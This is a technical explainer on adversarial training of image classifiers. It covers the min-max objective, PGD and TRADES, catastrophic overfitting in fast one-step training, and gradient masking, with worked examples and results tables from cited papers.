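When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014, they minimised a weighted average of two losses, one on the original image x and one on its FGSM example x′:

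α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y)

Setting α to 0.5 gave ordinary and attacked images equal weight. On MNIST, adversarial training cut the network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on images with random changes of up to the same size still got 86% to 90% of the FGSM examples wrong. Random noise helped little because the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, while the changes in an attack all push the output the same way.

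The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was high, at 81.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it didn't measure how well the network would resist a stronger attack.

Mądry and colleagues started from the goal instead of from a particular attack. They wanted the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S contains every perturbation δ that the threat model allows, for example those within ε in the L∞ norm, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the parameters fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss on each image the most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s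 and 1940s.

Training on FGSM examples roughly solves the same problem, using a single step to approximate the inner maximisation. The min-max objective has no separate term for clean images, but it still limits their loss. The unmodified image is one of the allowed inputs (δ = 0), so its loss can never exceed the worst-case loss.

### The training loop

In practice the defender alternates between attacking and training:

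1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD from there for a fixed number of steps, keeping the network's parameters frozen.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still using the original correct labels.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, treating the perturbations as constants, and update the parameters.
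6. Go on to the next batch, and keep cycling through the training set.

Perturbations become outdated as the parameters change, so the defender must recompute them each time an image is reused in training. Each reuse also starts from a new random point, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times on the same batch.

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

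### A linear model, worked exactly

For a linear model, the inner maximisation has an exact answer. Take a classifier with three inputs and two classes, +1 and −1, which answers with the sign of the score w·x. Let the weights be w = (2, −1, 0.5), the input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and the correct label +1. The margin, which is the score multiplied by the label, is

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

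The margin is positive, so the answer is correct. To lower the margin, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε decreases the first and third inputs by ε, because their weights are positive, and increases the second by ε, because its weight is negative. This reduces the margin by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. No allowed perturbation can reduce it more, since every input has already moved as far as it can in the harmful direction. The factor 3.5 is the sum of the absolute weights, or the L1 norm of w.

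At ε = 0.1 the attacked input is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and the margin is 0.25, so the prediction does not change. At ε = 0.2 the input is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and the margin is −0.1, so the prediction changes. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.6/3.5, or about 0.17. FGSM finds the worst perturbation in one step because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

With the inner problem solved, the outer one becomes ordinary training on a slightly different loss. For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, it is

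ln( 1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y · w·x ) )

The defender can lower this loss by finding weights that give a larger margin for the same L1 norm. With w = (0, 0, 3.5), for example, the margin on this input rises to 1.4 before the attack. The attacker can still subtract only 3.5ε, so at ε = 0.2 a margin of 0.7 remains. Adversarial training therefore tends to shift weight onto the input features with the strongest signal. A real model has to find weights that work for thousands of images at once, which is much harder.

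Such a calculation isn't possible for deep networks, because they are only roughly linear. The loss can have many separate peaks within the budget, and the highest may not be at a corner, where every pixel has moved by the full ε. Searching the corners alone would mean checking 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶, for an MNIST image. PGD finds one of the peaks, but the defender can't tell whether there is a higher one.

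### Does a low training loss guarantee robustness?

Mądry and colleagues hoped to defend networks against future attacks as well as existing ones. They argued that if the worst-case loss is low, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. In practice, this requires PGD to come close to the true worst case, and training on the gradients at its adversarial examples to reduce the worst-case loss. Later work has tested all three parts of the argument.

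#### What a low worst-case loss implies

If an image's worst-case cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it. This is because when the network gets an image wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has at most 50% and the loss is at least ln 2. If the worst-case loss averages 0.1 over a set of images, then at most 0.1/0.69 of them, or about 14%, can have an adversarial example.

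But a high loss does not imply a wrong answer, and this causes trouble for the attacker. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, gave an example, which works out as follows with ten classes. Suppose the attacker can reach two points:

- At point A, the correct class has a probability of 11%, one other class has 9% and the remaining eight have 10% each. The answer is still correct, but the loss is 2.21.
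- At point B, the correct class has 49% and a single rival has 51%. The answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71.

Even with a perfect search, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses point A and misses the adversarial example at point B. A defender who trains on point A may therefore be optimising the wrong objective.

A low enough worst-case cross-entropy loss means that no allowed attack can succeed, so Robey and colleagues went too far in concluding that using cross-entropy in this way removes all guarantees. Their objection does apply to networks whose worst-case loss stays high on many images, including the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues.

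The proposed remedy is for the attacker to maximise the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, instead of cross-entropy. This difference is positive exactly when the network scores the wrong class above the correct one. The attacker runs one attack for each wrong class and keeps the best result, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 this attack matched AutoAttack. Training against it corrected the flaw in cross-entropy and avoided robust overfitting, but gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training.

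#### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD misses much worse perturbations by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The peaks the runs found were about as far apart as random points within the budget, so the runs had not all ended up in the same place. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD.

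They accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist, but thought attackers would struggle to find them. They compared this to cryptography, which also assumes that an attacker has limited computing power.

The conjecture has held up fairly well, but PGD somewhat overestimates robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Its accuracy was 50.34% under 100-step PGD but 46.74% under AutoAttack, so at least 3.6% of the test images had an adversarial example within the budget that PGD missed.

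For small networks, an exact search can determine whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the fact that many networks consist of linear steps joined by simple switches, most commonly the ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Their program first identifies the switches that cannot change anywhere within the budget. It represents each of the others as a yes-or-no variable and passes the problem to an optimisation solver, which either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

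For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, the program found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. It also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did on networks trained by various robust training methods, including PGD training.

Exact search is far too slow to replace PGD in training. On a small MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds per image, so one pass through the 60,000 training images would take more than two days. They also noted that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since the true worst case may be worse than anything PGD finds. A low loss under PGD is therefore good evidence of robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

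#### Whether the gradients are valid

Step 5 of the training loop treats the perturbation as a constant. Yet when the parameters change, the attacker's best perturbation usually changes too. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which the defender can ignore this. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can reach. If exactly one perturbation δ* reaches it, and the loss varies smoothly with θ, then

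∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

For a very small change in the parameters, the maximum loss and the loss at the worst-case perturbation δ* change at the same rate, so the gradient of the loss at the worst-case example is also the gradient of the maximum loss.

Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, although Mądry and colleagues argued that training practically never lands on one. More importantly, PGD may find only a local peak. They replied that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. This shows that training makes progress against the perturbations in that region, but not necessarily against the worst one in the whole budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says outright that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but that adversarial training works well in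 practice.

Mądry and colleagues also wrongly concluded from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises that loss, however small the learning rate.

This can happen when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. In a network with two parameters, a and b, the loss might change as 2a + b under one perturbation and as −a + b under the other. A step against the gradient of 2a + b might lower a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. That reduces the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering b alone would have reduced both.

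Latorre and colleagues designed a training method that avoids this error. Networks trained with it gained robustness faster early in training, and the training was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still gave better results for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a widely used way of rescaling a network's internal values. Latorre and colleagues said that current theory could not explain why. The best support for PGD's gradients is therefore the practical evidence that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained with them.

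### The results of 2017

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small convolutional network, 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a budget of ε = 0.3. After ordinary training, a network of this design classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM. After adversarial training it scored 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM.

Stronger attacks reduced accuracy only gradually. It was 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 90.4% when the attacker could try 20 random starts per image. The strongest attack tested, with 100 steps and 20 starts, left it at 89.3%. Extra starts made some difference even though they reached similar losses, probably because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the classification of an image already close to the decision boundary.

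The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of size 2/255, a budget of 8/255 and two versions of a residual network, one with layers ten times wider than the other. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, adversarial | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
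| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, adversarial | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

An attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss reduced the wide network's accuracy to 46.8%, about the same as 20-step PGD did, which fits the conjecture that PGD is close to the best gradient attack. Adversarial examples from an ordinarily trained copy of the network had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

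These were large gains at the time, and Mądry and colleagues believed that nobody had reached such levels against so broad a set of attacks. They also called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The network misclassified more than half of the test images under attack, so it was nowhere near the low worst-case loss that would have provided a guarantee.

The MNIST network did so much better partly because the task allows a shortcut. The researchers found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which compared single pixels with a brightness threshold. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, so a threshold removes most small changes while leaving the digit intact. Colour photographs have no such simple fix. Thresholding was only part of the explanation even on MNIST. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand, without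 adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

### Why small networks failed to train

Mądry and colleagues also trained MNIST networks of increasing size, starting with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and doubling the size each time. Even the small networks learned to read digits with ordinary training, but the smallest ones gave the same answer to every image after PGD training at ε = 0.3.

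Part of the reason is that a robust classifier has to separate the boxes of radius ε around the training images, while an ordinary one only has to separate the images themselves, which are single points. A simple boundary that passes between the points may cut through many of the boxes, and a small network may be unable to represent the more complicated boundary that would avoid them.

A network that assigns a probability of 10% to each of ten classes, whatever the image, has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If a network is too small to achieve an average worst-case loss below 2.30, this constant prediction is the best solution to the min-max problem, even though it is useless for classification.

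The linear example behaves the same way. With ε above 0.4, the attacker can set all three inputs to zero, which makes the score zero whatever the weights are. The loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) proves more generally that adversarial training of linear models produces a constant classifier once the budget is large enough. It also reports that large budgets make it harder for deep networks to escape a poor starting region. A network could therefore get stuck on a constant answer even if it is large enough to do better.

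In the CIFAR-10 table, making the network ten times wider raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1, so the extra capacity mostly improved accuracy on ordinary images. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, cite the performance gap between large and lightweight networks as the reason for distilling robustness from the large ones into the lightweight ones.

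### TRADES: separating accuracy from robustness

The min-max objective combines two kinds of error. A network can fail under attack because it gets the clean image wrong anyway, or because it gets the clean image right but a decision boundary lies within the budget. Zhang and colleagues showed that robust error is exactly the sum of the two, and they designed a training method, TRADES, with a separate term for each. Writing f(x) for the network's probabilities, the objective is

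min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of D( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how much the network's probabilities change under attack. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for D, while Lee and Chung write it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a closely related measure. The attacker tries to move the output away from the network's prediction for the clean image, whether or not that prediction was correct. Because the second term needs no labels, the defender can also use unlabelled images for it.

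The training loop stays almost the same, except that PGD now maximises D. PGD has to start from a slightly shifted image because D is at its minimum at the original image, so its gradient there is zero.

The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls how much clean accuracy the defender gives up for a more stable output. They illustrated the two extremes with inputs on a line divided into strips of width ε, with labels alternating between strips. A classifier that follows the strips is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can push any input into the neighbouring strip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. The objective leads to the first classifier as β goes to zero and to the constant one as β grows without limit.

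Real data behave less drastically. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. A further increase to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST the choice hardly matters, because clean accuracy stays above 99% throughout.

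With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. TRADES was less accurate on clean inputs, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%. A 1,000-step attack lowered its accuracy only slightly further, to 56.43%. The method won the defence track of a 2018 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, out of about 2,000 submissions.

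More recent comparisons give TRADES a much smaller lead. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of large network with both methods. Under AutoAttack, TRADES scored 49.33% and PGD training 48.18%. The gap was just as small under 20-step PGD, so the stronger attack doesn't explain why the lead shrank, but differences in how the researchers trained the networks probably do. PGD training scored several points higher than in 2019, which suggests that part of TRADES's original gain came from comparison with a weak baseline.

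### Refinements from 2026

Researchers have since proposed many changes to the objective, and the size of the reported gain often depends on the attack. MART is a typical example. According to Lee and Chung, it adds a TRADES-style stability term to the loss on attacked images and gives that term more weight when the network has little confidence in the correct class. In Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-10, MART beat PGD training by 1.8 points under 10-step PGD, but the two were nearly equal under AutoAttack, at 46.70% and 46.74%.

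Wang and colleagues' own method, RAAT, grew out of an experiment on images close to the decision boundary, which an attacker could flip with a tenth of the usual budget. They found that weakening the training attack on these images barely affected final robustness and could improve clean accuracy. RAAT therefore uses weaker perturbations for them. It also adds a consistency term. For this, it makes two randomly altered versions of each image, such as different crops, attacks both and blends the results. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blended image matches its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions.

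On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. Wang and colleagues also added the same ideas to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, and raised its clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. These gains are small, but both measures improved, whereas raising β in TRADES improves one at the expense of the other.

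Gonçalves and colleagues instead changed the network, adding a module called A3 that scales down some of its internal signals. During training, A3 also produces a version with the same signals scaled up, and the loss is lower when the network does better with the scaled-down version. Adding A3 to PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%.

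In a further test, the researchers trained with the module and then switched it off. Accuracy was 51.56% under 20-step PGD and 46.72% under AutoAttack, so scaling the signals at test time had added about 7 points against PGD but barely half a point against AutoAttack. Most of the gain against PGD probably comes from making that attack less effective. The gain of roughly 2.4 points that remains under AutoAttack with the module off is better evidence of a more robust network.

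### Assumptions about attacker and model

Adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against attackers with full access to the parameters, then published their code and invited others to break the networks. A method that only hides gradients, as defensive distillation did, would probably not withstand such attacks for long.

Adversarial training assumes that the attacker stays within S, the set of allowed changes, because the objective does not reward resistance to any others. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply once the limit on the size of the attacker's changes rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training.

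The correct answer also has to stay the same everywhere in S. With a budget above 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the digits apart. Mądry and colleagues used this to cast doubt on the 70% accuracy that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported at ε = 0.7, since a high score at that budget can only mean that the attack was too weak.

PGD needs a loss whose gradients with respect to the input are useful. If those gradients are misleading, the inner maximisation fails without warning, and the network trains on examples that are much easier than the worst case. The model must also be large enough to separate the boxes around the training images, and the defender needs enough compute for many gradient computations per update.

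## Gradient masking: when attacks fail but the model is not robust

A model masks its gradients when attacks that follow them miss adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. This raises its measured robust accuracy without making it safer. Defensive distillation masked gradients by making them vanish in the softmax. Adversarial training can also mask them, because it only minimises the loss under the training attack, and a network can lower that loss by making the attack worse at finding adversarial examples.

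### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0.50, and the budget is 0.10, so the attacker can reach any value from 0.40 to 0.60. Compare two models:

- Model A gives the correct class a probability of 95% everywhere from 0.40 to 0.56. Above 0.56 the probability falls in a straight line to 15% at 0.60.
- Model B gives the correct class a probability of 80% at 0.50. This falls steadily to 60% at 0.60 and rises in the other direction.

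Model A's loss is flat at the input 0.50, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the input unchanged. PGD also fails unless its random start lands above 0.56, which happens one time in five. Yet testing every value from 0.40 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01 shows that model A gets 0.59 and 0.60 wrong. Model B has a clear gradient, which FGSM follows to 0.60, the worst point within the budget, and model B still gets that point right.

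| | Loss at x = 0.50 | Loss under FGSM | Worst loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (masked) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| Model B (robust) | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Model A looks better when judged by FGSM. A nonzero gradient can also point the attack in the wrong direction. If model A's probability rose very slightly between 0.40 and 0.56, FGSM would move the input left to 0.40, away from the adversarial examples.

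Training on FGSM examples would favour model A because its loss on them is lower. Much the same happens in real networks.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported an early sign of trouble in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an Inception v3 network on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Altering the test images with FGSM by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps made them easier to classify, raising the network's accuracy from 76.6% to 88.7%.

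They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. Because one-step patterns are simple and predictable, a network can learn to infer the label from them. The effect vanished when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterative attack, or a one-step attack that ignores the correct label and targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A network trained and tested with this least-likely-class attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

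*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation. It reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct labels. It argues that one-step training can always produce label leaking, because a step along the gradient may start to lower the loss instead of raising it. Both explanations could be true, since access to the label could make an existing problem worse.

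Removing the leak did not make the network robust. The network trained on the least-likely-class attack kept about 74% accuracy against that attack at a budget of 16 brightness steps. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% against the iterative version, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that iterative adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks, which would make them less useful to a black-box attacker.

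### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, attacked the same ImageNet network in other ways and found it less robust than it had seemed. The table shows how often it and an ordinary Inception v3 gave a wrong answer at a budget of 16/256. Both networks get 22% of clean images wrong.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
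|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, transferred from another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Access to the parameters helps an attacker a great deal against the ordinary network, but against the adversarially trained one, the attacker does better by using a different network's gradients. The most effective attack in the table moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then uses the other half for a gradient step. It beat two gradient steps while computing only one gradient, so a random step from the original image worked better than following the adversarially trained network's gradient there.

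The gradients were larger on average than in the ordinary network, whereas defensive distillation makes them vanish. But the loss surface had become sharply curved close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Adversarial examples made on this network were also weaker against other, undefended networks, because training had degraded the attack itself.

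Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to the one-step training objective, which a model can satisfy with a low loss in two ways. Either no allowed perturbation raises the loss much, as with model B, or the one-step attack finds only weak perturbations, as with model A. The objective does not favour the robust solution.

To counter gradient masking, ensemble adversarial training generates adversarial examples by alternately attacking the current network and a few fixed, pre-trained ones. The current network cannot weaken perturbations computed from the other networks' gradients, so it has to learn to classify the perturbed inputs correctly.

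This worked well against transferred attacks. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under the black-box attacks tested fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. For the larger Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate under attack fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. That network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences.

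Ensemble adversarial training did not work against white-box attackers. Iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step succeeded about as often as before. The method therefore defends against transferred attacks, but a network trained with it can still fail badly once its parameters are public.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because PGD training is so slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could produce real robustness after a small change, which was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten random starts:

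| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The FGSM runs with a random start took about 12 minutes each, and the PGD run took 69. Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training on their own attack with a random first step, but their MNIST network scored only 18.0% under PGD. Wong and colleagues traced the difference to the random start, which has to be able to land anywhere within the budget, and the gradient step, which has to be large enough.

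The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. At first, the network becomes fairly robust to PGD. Then, within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to zero. Accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises, so the training loss does not reveal the collapse. Wong and colleagues recommended running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping as soon as accuracy collapses. This saved runs that would otherwise have failed, but with lower clean accuracy.

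They suspected that the training examples lacked variety. FGSM started from the original image changes each pixel by either the full budget or nothing, so the network may learn to resist only changes of those sizes. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on collapsed networks tended to change pixels by intermediate amounts.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation for the benefit of a random start. Part of the gradient step cancels the random shift or runs into the limit of the budget, so the total perturbation is shorter on average, and a straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. This explains why a step of 16/255 brought the collapse back. It also implies that larger budgets will cause problems, as happened at a budget of 16/255, where training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared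 with 30.65% for PGD training.

Random starts also only delay the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that, in longer runs on CIFAR-10, random starts moved it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

### Recent work on cause and cure

Researchers have since looked for earlier signs of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal adversarial examples", training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, the same reversal that produced label leaking on ImageNet. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and penalising them prevented it in the paper's experiments with almost no extra computation.

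*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a network gives whenever a particular trigger appears in its input. The trigger here would be the pattern that the one-step attack adds. On this view, many earlier fixes addressed only symptoms, such as a lack of variety in the training examples.

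The most detailed measurements come from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints:

- accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
- clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%;
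- the cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

A weak iterative attack made the network look robust. Accuracy appeared to rise to 86% under 3-step PGD, while 10-step PGD was breaking the network.

Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, and this average stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does little to move the weights back once they have drifted.

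This suggested measuring accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch and, if it has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, replacing the weights with their running average. Pan added this rule to a fast training method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the rule, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The timing of the reset matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by one epoch, and the network finished at 7.94%.

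With only four runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%, by Pan's calculation. One collapsed run of the underlying method also kept a high PGD score on the held-out images, so the rule would not have caught it. The fix also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan reports that this drift has a consistent direction, so something must be driving it. The measurements do more to explain why a collapse doesn't reverse than why it starts, which the work on abnormal examples and backdoors may help explain.

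*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks, data and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.49% under AutoAttack and took 7,027 seconds. The best fast methods scored about 50% in well under half the time. Some fast methods were unreliable. ELLE averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that one run ended close to zero. NuAT, the best fast method on CIFAR-10, scored 25.37% under 10-step PGD on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but only 14.41% under AutoAttack.

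*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes preventing catastrophic overfitting without random noise by adjusting the norm of the one-step attack during training. This takes only 2% more computation than plain FGSM training. However, the paper's best reported CIFAR-10 result under AutoAttack, 49.62%, used a noisy start and an extra loss term. Fast training can now come close to PGD training, but the defender still has to check every finished network with a strong attack.

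### Masking in TRADES

Using several attack steps in training makes masking less likely but does not rule it out. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as more common in one-step training, not exclusive to it, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found a related failure in TRADES, which trains with a multi-step attack. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings, changing only the random seed. These are two of them:

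| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square (black-box) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would pick the unstable one, which is only half as robust as the other. Square, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

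The risk depends heavily on the training settings. Li and colleagues trained ten times with each combination of settings and counted a run as unstable if PGD accuracy exceeded Square accuracy by at least 8 points. When β, the weight on keeping the output stable under attack, was 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size. With β = 3, ten runs were unstable for batches of 128 images, seven for 256 and none for 512. With β = 6, at most one run was unstable at each batch size. Lower learning rates also helped. The finding casts doubt on results at low β that rest on PGD alone, but not on the best-known TRADES results, which used β = 6.

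Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the stability term in TRADES, which training can lower by making the network's loss surface so rugged that the attack gets stuck. In the unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones, as in label leaking.

To detect this during training they used a measure called FOSC. For an adversarial example xᵏ that an attack has reached after k steps, it is

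FOSC(xᵏ) = max over δ ∈ S of (x + δ − xᵏ) · ∇ₓL(xᵏ)

FOSC estimates how much further the attacker could raise the loss by continuing in a straight line from xᵏ. A value near zero means the attack has converged, and a high value means it stopped where it should have been able to raise the loss further. FOSC rose sharply when the network became unstable. It would not flag model A in the one-dimensional example, though, because FOSC is zero when the gradient is zero.

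Some unstable runs recovered on their own, and their clean accuracy fell slightly as they did. Li and colleagues therefore suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC crosses a threshold, which they found could trigger recovery.

### Obfuscated gradients

In all these cases the network learned to mask its gradients during training. Other defences have masking built into their design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this obfuscated gradients and distinguished three types:

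| Type | Cause | How the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or unstable arithmetic | Run the defence normally, but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing gradients | A long chain of repeated computation | Rewrite the input in terms of another variable, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain |

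The technique for shattered gradients is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the averaging method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and the change of variable is called reparameterisation.

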